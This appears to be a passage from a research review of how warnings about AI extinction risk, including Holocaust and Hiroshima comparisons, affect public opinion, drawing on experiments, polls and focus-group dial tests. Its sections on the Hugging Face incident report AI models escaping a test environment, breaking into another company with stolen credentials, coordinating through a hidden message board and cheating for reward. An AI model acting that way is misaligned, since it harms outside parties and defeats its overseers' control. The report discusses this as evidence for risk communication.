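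In the study's other packets, describing AI in human terms made little difference to readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues infer that a text's content matters more than its style. This is consistent with the small effect of the word "genocide" in the Congo experiment.

### Experts and newcomers

Some safeguards depend on the cooperation of people who build AI, who may react to messages about its risks differently from the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. The survey was part of a summer fellowship, probably in 2024. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." Each then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again.

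One text, by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, explained the difficulty of making AI pursue human goals. Another came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. A third was an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns mainly about technologies other than AI, and a fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither extinction nor artificial general intelligence.

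Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. No text was clearly better than the others at changing opinions, though the experts found Russell's the most convincing. Field suggests that the experts hold robust worldviews and may become defensive when challenged.

The sample is too small to support much of that. Only 87 people completed the part of the survey after the reading, or about 22 per text. Groups of that size give an experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is at least about 0.85, far larger than most effects of fear appeals. Field's result rules out a large persuasive effect but not a modest one.

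The written comments are more informative about dismissal. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and a lack of evidence. Others objected that their text extrapolated from a trend line, and one compared this to predicting that transistors will shrink below the smallest possible length. These readers were looking for flaws in the reasoning, and an atrocity analogy would give them more flaws to object to.

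Joy's full essay discusses Hiroshima and the scientists who built the bomb. Even if the excerpt kept some of this discussion, it also differed from the other texts in author, subject and argument, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of mentioning this history.

Newcomers seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction, and then Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, raised counterarguments in a longer conversation. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

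Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which was only one step on a scale of wide bands. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

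Kestin and Soares had no control group, and Soares gave the talk they studied. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would face little interference. So the study shows that a blunt extinction warning can persuade people who come to hear it, but it is weak evidence about people who would rather not hear one.

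Counterarguments didn't stop the Harvard audience from becoming more worried, but they seem to have had a large effect in an informal AI Impacts survey. Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran four rounds of the survey, in which Americans read arguments for AI risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, calls the results very confusing and the poll "small and scrappy". One reader of the results commented that adding counterarguments had dramatically reversed the effect.

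Nearly all the experiments with AI messages, like the tests of foreign-policy analogies, gave participants only one side of the argument, so a warning may have less effect in a public debate than it did in these experiments.

### How opinion has changed since the experiments

Many more Americans worry about AI causing human extinction now than when most of these experiments took place, but the increase is mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

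The Oxford student noticed that Republicans saw more risk from AI but were less willing to regulate it. A warning today would reach a different audience, who may take concern about extinction as a sign of political allegiance. An atrocity comparison could strengthen that association if listeners hear it as an attack on their party or its allies in the industry.

Other polls from September 2026 show widespread concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

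Effects measured in 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate what a new warning would achieve. People new to the topic may be the most likely to change their minds, and fewer of them are left to persuade. When 86% already support independent standards, no message could raise that support by more than 14 percentage points. Messages probably have more room to change whether people treat AI as a priority, back a particular bill or contact a legislator, but most of these experiments didn't report those outcomes.

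The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who uses a genocide comparison to call for a ban would therefore be asking for more than most of the public wants.

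## Surveys and focus groups that compare AI messages

Most experiments on AI risk messages compare people who read a warning with people who didn't. A few researchers have tested messages against each other to help campaigners who have room for only one. Their advice differs. One team concluded that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Another found that people took talk of catastrophe more seriously after hearing about something an AI system had already done.

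### Ranking 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

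This method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose. If they rated the messages one at a time, they could give nearly all of them top marks. A simple version of the score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

A message scores +1 if people choose it as the most compelling every time they see it, and −1 if they always choose it as the least compelling. A score of 0 means people choose it as the most and least compelling equally often.

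The themes of jobs and children did best, and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the first theme and the last. Wording is a bigger concern, because only three messages represented each theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average was zero. A different message about extinction could presumably have changed the extinction theme's score too.

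People also don't always know what would make them act. Focus group participants worried a lot about jobs but rarely connected this to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top theme may therefore lead to fewer calls to legislators than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to advise campaigns in which all three organisations have an interest. They also want protection from extinction, so they had no obvious motive to make that theme fail. But when they chose the messages, they already had a theory about which would win, because they had picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes from a Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025.

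### What last place means

A message can rank last in a comparison and still persuade people. Suppose 10% of the public would sign a petition for AI safety testing without seeing any message. The table gives two invented cases, with the share who would sign after reading each of four messages.

| Message | Sign in case A | Sign in case B | Score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 20% | 10% | +1 |
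| Harm to children | 18% | 9% | 0 |
| Biological weapons | 16% | 7% | 0 |
| Extinction | 14% | 5% | −1 |

If people judge correctly which message would move them most, they will choose the jobs message as the most compelling and the extinction message as the least in both cases. But the extinction message increases signatures by 40% in case A and halves them in case B. A message test can't distinguish the two cases unless it includes a group that sees no message.

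Some message also has to score badly, even if all the messages are good. Every question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" choice, so if the messages appear equally often, their scores always add up to zero.

Case A seems closer to the truth for extinction, at least in surveys, because the Oxford student's frightening article increased support for a regulator. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low rank partly with terror management theory, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that it applies to messages about AI.

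The ranking is still useful to a campaigner who can send only one message and wants the strongest. It is less useful for judging atrocity analogies, because none of the six themes or the tactics listed in the paper includes a comparison with a past event. The closest theme is weapons of mass destruction, which appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. A Hiroshima comparison might reach some of the same people, though it recalls a past bombing rather than warning about a weapon someone could build.

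Trippenbach and colleagues argue more broadly that campaigns may not need to persuade the public about extinction. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and these rules would also help against more extreme dangers. They admit that this anger could instead lead only to age limits and parental controls. If the strategy works, campaigns would not need to risk using an atrocity analogy to persuade people about extinction.

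### When executives' warnings failed

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reaches a similar conclusion about support for safeguards. In a dial test, people continuously adjust a dial to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it. Engagious ran its first round with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and its second on 13 and 20 August.

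The scripts favoured six policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch" for emergencies, and the government would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres. In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

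The script did less well at making catastrophe seem plausible. It cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

Distrust may be part of the reason. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. But this distrust can't be the whole explanation, because it is so widespread that many liberals must share it. Conservatives may also have suspected that the warnings were an argument for more government, which they disliked. Even in the second round, they accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

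For that round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had sounded like conjecture or fearmongering now seemed like a real possibility.

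### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI, whose models were responsible, has confirmed the main facts. It first described its part in the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It had been testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online through a previously unknown flaw in software that connected their environment to the outside. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then used stolen login details and further flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems and take them.

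OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, after the dial tests had ended. It describes agents that were supposed to work separately but left each other messages, shared findings and divided up the work. At least one noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the dangerous actions.

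Engagious also describes the model as "engaging in deception", which OpenAI's accounts support less clearly. They describe cheating and forged credentials, but OpenAI does not list deception among the four patterns of bad behaviour it blames for the incident, which are cheating for reward, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Campaigners who tell the story would be safer describing the break-in and leaving out the claim about deception.

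The incident also lacks a villain, which makes it a better introduction to losing control of AI than most atrocities. The models were trying too hard to pass a test, although the phrase "went rogue" in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) may suggest a rebellion.

### How much the dial tests can show

Engagious doesn't report sample sizes or dial scores, so nobody can calculate how large the effect was or whether chance could explain it. It also changed several parts of the script at once. The first script included the claim that AI is making people "dumber", which did poorly because users didn't think it applied to them. In the second script, Engagious replaced this with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. It also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction.

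Any of these changes could have made participants more receptive to the rest. Two or three more weeks of AI news could have had the same effect, although most participants hadn't heard about this incident. OpenAI had admitted its role a week before the first round, so first-round participants could have heard about it too.

One reason to take the result seriously is that it surprised Engagious, which had expected to gain credibility by starting with present-day worries, such as jobs and harm to children, and then moving on to catastrophe. It hadn't expected to need a real example as well. The finding also fits the Bosnian and *St. Louis* experiments, in which a concrete past case helped people judge a present one.

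The role of science fiction is worth testing separately. Participants responded to the script by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks the script may have given them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like fantasy. Both could be right if films help people picture the danger and real incidents persuade them that it isn't just fiction. Engagious lists no participant who mentioned Hiroshima or the Holocaust, perhaps because an escaped computer program seems more like *Terminator* than like a bombed city.

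Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised longer lives, more food and a stronger economy. Participants disbelieved many of its claims. This is one of the few tests of what AI's defenders might say, but a real opponent would have more reason to write a good script and might point out that nobody died at Hugging Face. Some conservative men objected on their own that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did. Most of them supported a binding international agreement.

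### A Harvard audience that heard the argument in full

Blunt talk of extinction can persuade people when they have more time to consider it. In surveys by Kestin and Soares at a Harvard book event in March 2026, newcomers to the subject became considerably more worried after a short talk and a longer discussion. Their average confidence in their own estimates also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

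About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people across the two. Some of the other 40 who answered the first survey may have left early or lost interest, and people who disliked the talk could be overrepresented among them. The average estimate of the risk rose by 6.4 percentage points among the 89. If the 40 hadn't changed their minds at all, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points. To cancel the rise, they would have had to lower their estimates by an average of about 14 points, which seems unlikely.

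Missing answers are therefore a smaller problem than the self-selected audience and the lack of a control group. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may also feel some pressure to give one, even in an anonymous survey.

One question asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Although the dates differ, these figures suggest that responses to a catastrophe comparison depend heavily on the audience. They don't show whether the comparison itself helped, because nobody saw the statement without it.

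### Opinion after the September warnings

In September 2026, extinction warnings from people in the AI industry drew wide coverage. Public concern and support for safeguards should have risen if the warnings persuaded people, and might have fallen if such warnings generally repelled them, although this was not an experiment.

Polls from before and after seem to show an enormous rise in concern. The earlier polls include a survey of 3,008 registered voters, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), and a spring YouGov survey about technology in general.

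| When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 3 June (Jain) | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Spring (YouGov) | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Mid-September (The Express Tribune) | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds |
| Late September (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

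Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a more exact figure for what appears to be the same mid-September poll.

Most of the apparent rise could come from the wording. Someone who puts the odds of extinction at 10% could reject the first statement and accept the other three without changing their mind.

Repeated questions are a better guide, and the answers to them changed less. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. At the end of September the figure was 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. Because the question was about daily life, it may not show whether people became more worried about extinction.

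YouGov measured the rise in concern among liberals by repeating a question from 2023, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise came in September. Attitudes had already been worsening for months. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found growing concern in June, especially about jobs, and Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened this year after improving for two years. The Hugging Face incident also came before the warnings and could account for some of any later increase.

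Party differences are clearer. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. An earlier survey of 16 worries about AI by Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and behaviour, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap may not have grown as much as their results suggest. Still, a speaker who warns of catastrophe now has a more sceptical audience on the right, the same people the executives' warnings failed to convince.

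Support for safeguards was high before September and stayed high. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In its September poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported in early October that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. The questions differed, so the results can't show whether support rose, but they give reason to doubt that the warnings provoked a large backlash against regulation.

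People are less united on how far to restrict AI. In late September, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, with little difference between the parties. In a poll of voters earlier that month, only half said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). By the end of October, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). But in the September Quinnipiac poll, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

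Only 6% of voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two top issues, and this may be the number campaigners most need to change. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but still left AI off their list. Repeating the top-issues question would reveal more about the September warnings than another poll about concern.

### A recent incident or a distant atrocity

The dial tests suggest that people who doubt an AI catastrophe want evidence that AI could behave dangerously. A recent incident can provide some, and Bayes' rule shows why an atrocity usually can't. The rule describes how much an event should change someone's belief in a danger:

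$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the event if the danger is real}}{\text{chance of the event if it isn't}}$$

Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. Learning of such a break-in should raise the listener's odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. The United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945 whether or not AI is dangerous, so that event is equally likely either way and the listener should stay at 5%.

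A listener could reasonably choose a smaller number than three. OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had switched off some safeguards. It eventually caught them, and they obtained only limited private data. Someone who thinks any capable hacking program would do the same will barely change their mind. The incident shows that a company can lose control of a system for days, but it is much weaker evidence that the loss could become permanent or kill anyone.

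Hiroshima can still be evidence for a listener who doubts that well-meaning scientists would build something terrible because they feared a rival. But in the health trials, warnings worked better when they addressed likelihood as well as severity, and the incident provides more evidence about likelihood.

The incident also suggests safeguards more naturally. A listener who hears that agents used a hidden message board for weeks can see the point of outside testing, incident reporting and a way to shut systems down. But people can draw other lessons from it. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that safety requires openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". A supporter of strict licensing would want the opposite. Campaigners who use the incident therefore have to name the policy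 they want, as they would with Hiroshima.

Nobody has compared the two kinds of example directly. Engagious' second script would be a good starting point. Researchers could randomly give people a version with the Hugging Face passage, a Hiroshima passage of equal length, both, or neither, and keep the rest of the script the same. For some people, the Hiroshima passage may add something only once the Hugging Face incident has convinced them that the danger is real, in which case it would help only in the version with both.

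Such an experiment should also follow people for longer. The message test, the dial tests and the Harvard surveys measured only immediate reactions, not whether anyone later signed a petition or called a legislator. The incident may also become less effective over time, since its effect in August came partly from shock, and listeners who already know the story may not be shocked again.

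## What happened when campaigners used such comparisons

Participants in an experiment can reject an analogy, but the experiment doesn't reproduce the public reaction to a real campaign. In a campaign, critics respond, journalists choose which sentence to quote, and the speaker may have to apologise. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare have faced this kind of reaction several times.

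### An archbishop's apology

In autumn 2021, during the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, told the BBC that future generations would condemn leaders who failed to act on climate change more strongly than people now condemn the politicians who ignored what was happening in Nazi Germany. He said failure would "allow a genocide on an infinitely greater scale". He quickly apologised, saying it was "never right to make comparisons with the atrocities brought by the Nazis".

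Welby had a better case than most people who invoke the Holocaust. Droughts, crop failures and mass migration could help cause actual genocides. Even Omer Bartov, a Holocaust historian who is uneasy about environmental histories of the subject, expects conflicts over scarce resources that could become genocidal. Welby had also acknowledged the difference in intent, describing a genocide that would happen "indirectly, by negligence, recklessness". He was criticized anyway, so a similar qualification may not protect a speaker who compares AI to the Holocaust.

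A week later Insulate Britain, which wanted the government to insulate homes, posted on social media that people who knew about the climate crisis and stayed silent would be remembered as bystanders, like the Germans who were passive as the Nazis persecuted Jews. Karen Pollock, chief executive of the Holocaust Educational Trust, a British charity, replied, "This has to stop." She asked whether such campaigners ever thought about the people who had lived through the Holocaust.

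The comparison was already decades old. In 1989 Al Gore, then a US senator, published an article called "An Ecological Kristallnacht" in the *New York Times*. The title referred to the night in 1938 when Nazis attacked Jewish shops and synagogues across Germany. Gore wrote that many people had refused to see what was coming even after broken glass filled the streets, and that world leaders were now hesitating in the same way over the environment. He became vice-president less than four years later, so the article evidently didn't ruin his career, but this doesn't show that it persuaded anyone.

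While Welby, Insulate Britain and Gore all compared one failure to act with another, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) compared the harm itself. Its "Holocaust on your plate" campaign of 2003 and 2004 likened industrial farming to the murder of Europe's Jews. The historian Waitman Beorn, in *Historians can and should draw parallels between the 1930s and today*, describes a PETA video in which a voice that sounds like a Holocaust survivor's accompanies the claim that farm animals go through "the same process". The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, objected to the campaign. Several scholars who sympathised with animal rights thought the outrage had kept people from considering the argument.

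That is a judgment about the debate, but no published study appears to have tested whether any of these four comparisons changed people's views on climate policy or meat.

### What a scandal can show

A collection of scandals exaggerates how often comparisons cause them. Suppose 200 speakers compare some present danger to the Holocaust, and ten of them provoke public condemnation. Journalists report those ten cases and five of the others. Someone who searches the newspapers will find that ten of 15 comparisons, or 67%, caused a scandal, when the true figure is 5%. The news also leaves out listeners who find a comparison tasteless and stop paying attention.

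Some careful comparisons seem to have caused no controversy. After the Glasgow conference, the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust, which organises Britain's annual commemoration, published an article about how climate change could lead to mass violence. It referred to Sudan and to the starvation of Indigenous peoples in North America after the extermination of the buffalo, but not to the Holocaust. The article apparently drew no criticism, perhaps because it avoided the Holocaust, because its tone was measured, or because few people would accuse this organisation of exploiting atrocities. It also got far less attention than Welby did.

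Criticism from an institution is also weak evidence of how the public reacted. The Holocaust Educational Trust teaches people about the Holocaust, so its staff notice misuse that other listeners might accept or ignore. In Wayne and Zhukov's experiment, a comparison with the *St. Louis* increased average support for refugees even though at least one survivor objected to it. Welby's interview could have had a similar or opposite effect on viewers.

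The apology is better evidence of how such a comparison can hurt the speaker. Welby wanted to talk about climate negotiations but had to answer for a sentence about the Nazis. An AI researcher would face the same risk, with less public standing to protect them.

### The case against Holocaust comparisons

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum has made the fullest case against such comparisons. In *Why Holocaust Analogies Are Dangerous*, museum historian Edna Friedberg argues first that they hurt people who are still alive. For survivors, the Holocaust is the murder of their own parents and children, while other people bring it up to win an argument or an election.

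Friedberg also objects that careless comparisons reduce the Holocaust to a "flattened morality tale". People who use "Nazi" to mean "evil" learn nothing about the ordinary choices that made the genocide possible. Finally, such comparisons demonise opponents and shut down discussion of the problem at hand. Friedberg's examples come from the right and the left, including conservative commentators who likened students campaigning for gun control to the Hitler Youth.

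The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, calls such comparisons trivialisation. In a 2021 document, its examples included "Climate Holocaust", "the Holocaust on your plate" and "Babycaust", a word some opponents of abortion use. It also argued that drawing intellectual links with the Holocaust necessarily makes the genocide of the Jews seem less specific. In *The Times* in 2023, Pollock similarly went from criticising people who use the Holocaust as shorthand for anything they hate or fear to rejecting comparisons with present concerns in general.

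Such a broad rule is hard to apply consistently. In 2016 the Alliance itself suggested that themes from the Holocaust could inform the response to refugees. The Holocaust Educational Trust aims to teach the Holocaust's "relevance for today", which would be difficult without comparing anything to it.

### What historians defend

The argument over such comparisons intensified in June 2019, when Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called migrant detention centres on the US border "concentration camps". The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum responded that it "unequivocally rejects efforts to create analogies between the Holocaust and other events". Holocaust scholars wrote an open letter asking the museum to retract the statement. Scholars of other genocides supported them in a second letter, which the Institute on the Holocaust and Genocide in Jerusalem published.

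The Holocaust scholars called the museum's position "fundamentally ahistorical". They argued that education about the Holocaust is meant to alert people to dangerous developments, which requires pointing out similarities between different times and places. The genocide scholars said they too disliked "facile, mindless, and crass" analogies, but thought some were legitimate, particularly in comparative research on genocide.

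Ocasio-Cortez hadn't named the Holocaust. As the Institute observed, "concentration camps" can refer to many camps in history, but she had also said "never again", which most people associate with the Holocaust. If someone says "never again" about AI, listeners will probably hear a Holocaust comparison, even if the speaker doesn't intend one.

Beorn also defends comparisons, arguing that two events can be parallel without being equally severe. But he takes seriously the Holocaust scholar Deborah Lipstadt's objection that comparisons help officials escape responsibility by letting them talk about whether the comparison is appropriate instead of what they have done. This happened in the dispute over the border, when part of the argument about children in detention became an argument about a museum's policy on analogies.

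### Which comparisons these arguments cover

Friedberg's point about survivors applies to any publicity that uses their suffering, however accurate the comparison. This includes Hiroshima, since some of its survivors are still alive. Survivors don't all agree, though. The group who invoked the Holocaust to oppose deporting asylum seekers from Israel evidently thought their experience gave them a reason to compare. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to Cortés, because nobody living remembers the conquest of Mexico, although descendants of the conquered may resent seeing it in an advertisement.

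Whether a comparison seems to trivialise an atrocity depends partly on how serious the listener thinks the present danger is. Almost everyone finds it absurd to compare a football team's performance to the Holocaust, as the manager of Bristol Rovers did in 2021. Someone who expects AI to kill billions of people won't think that a comparison with the murder of six million trivialises those murders, but someone who regards extinction as science fiction will. The analogy is therefore most likely to offend the people the speaker still has to convince.

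The complaint about precision is strongest against slogans and insults. A one-sentence comparison of AI employees to Eichmann is the sort of shorthand Friedberg describes. Kokotajlo avoids this shorthand in his essay about the conquistadors by specifying which features of the conquest matter and considering the evidence against them.

The scholars' defence applies to only part of the AI debate. They defended comparisons between ways governments mistreat people, which would easily include a government using AI to track and persecute a minority. Extinction caused by a system that nobody meant to build is a different kind of event. A speaker could still compare how people respond to warnings in the two cases, much as Gore did, but the scholars' letters offer little support for calling AI development another Holocaust. The scholars also defended comparison as a way to understand history, so their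 argument doesn't show that it is a good way to win votes.

Campaigners should worry most about Lipstadt's objection, because it applies even to a comparison that historians would accept. An AI company can avoid discussing safety testing by spending an interview expressing shock at the word "Nazi".

Opponents can also use the history against campaigners. The Nazis wanted to conquer land in eastern Europe partly because they feared that Germany would run short of food. The historian Timothy Snyder points out that they were wrong, and that improvements in farming later gave Europe surpluses. Someone who doubts the danger from AI could conclude that the real lesson of the 1930s is to beware of people who demand drastic action against an imagined catastrophe.

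### *The Day After*

Campaigners looking for a successful example often cite *The Day After*, a drama about families in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, and estimates of its audience range from 80 to 100 million people. The film is a vivid warning about a possible future, not an atrocity analogy, and it has no clear villain. According to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), the Defense Department would cooperate only if the script made clear that the Soviet Union had started the war, and the filmmakers refused.

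Groups that wanted to freeze the number of nuclear weapons saw ABC's film as an opportunity. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how they organised viewing parties and discussion guides, while members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. One activist said that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives feared that the film would panic the public into supporting disarmament.

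Both sides were mostly wrong about the effects of *The Day After*. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. They also examined contacts with the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views on weapons or nuclear war, and it did not start a new antinuclear movement. The one surprising change was an increase in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose policies the activists opposed.

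Other polls had similar results. Overpeck cites one from George Washington University in which support for the freeze stayed the same, and another in which more people backed Reagan's nuclear policies after seeing the film. Support for a freeze may have had little room to grow, since as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured one by 1982.

In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) asked about feelings and intentions as well as policy, and found larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people had nuclear war on their minds more, but felt less able to help prevent it, thought survival less likely and had less desire to survive. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

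This only partly fits Witte's model, which predicts that frightened people who feel powerless will avoid the subject instead of resolving to act. The two studies are compatible if most of the people who resolved to act never did, as often happens. Crossen and colleagues looked for evidence of action and found no new campaign.

Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes among people who hadn't watched the film, which they attribute to the publicity and controversy around it. That is plausible, but other events could also have contributed, such as the Soviet Union walking out of arms talks three days after the broadcast. Non-viewers changed differently in a separate study of students, where 316 who didn't watch became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, while those who watched became more negative about nuclear weapons.

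The rise in support for Reagan may have come from the government's response to the film. David Gergen, the White House communications director, had complained that the film didn't address how to prevent a nuclear war. ABC refused to run one antinuclear group's advertisement during the broadcast or for 48 hours afterwards, but it interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz immediately after the film. He said that preventing nuclear war was the purpose of American policy. Frightened viewers who kept watching therefore heard the government's solution before the activists'. Nobody tested this explanation, but it suggests a risk in alarming the public about AI and leaving someone else to propose the solution.

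### One important viewer

The film may have had more influence through Reagan than through the public. He watched it at Camp David the month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" (Williams, 2018). In *The Day After*, an article about the film's influence, Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the screening, led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. Craig told GBH that the film caused only "a nominal shift in public opinion".

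Overpeck is also more sceptical about Reagan and sees no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Reagan went on deploying missiles in Europe and sped up research into missile defence. In the same diary entry, he concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war. Arms control came later, and the film's influence on it is difficult to separate from that of the crises of 1983. In early November, for example, Soviet forces had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations for an attack.

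If Craig is right, a frightening message that reaches someone with power can matter without changing average opinion. A survey of the public would miss that effect. But campaigners can't control what a president concludes, and Reagan's first thought was to strengthen the deterrent that the freeze movement distrusted.

### Did it work because people remembered Hiroshima?

Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* as a proven success at drawing attention to an issue and mobilising the public, and they argue that it drew its force from images of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War. The viewer studies support the claim about attention much better than the claim about mobilisation. This weakens the argument about the film's force, which is meant to explain a mobilisation that may mostly not have happened.

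The memory of bombed cities is also an odd explanation for an American audience, because no city on the American mainland was bombed in the Second World War, unlike cities in Germany, Britain and Japan. A viewer who was ten in August 1945 was 48 when the film was broadcast, so younger adults knew about Hiroshima only from pictures and school. Some of the people the film affected were too young to remember the bombings. Six months after the broadcast, one high-school student said the film had probably helped make nuclear weapons a major issue in deciding how to vote, although another said he and his friends considered it a flop.

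The film dramatised a danger that most of its audience already believed in. Hiroshima had shown what the weapon does to a city, and images can frighten people who weren't there, but viewers had more immediate reasons to be afraid. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, an online essay calling for a similar film about AI, mentions that many countries already had nuclear weapons and that there had been several close calls. In a poll from late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years.

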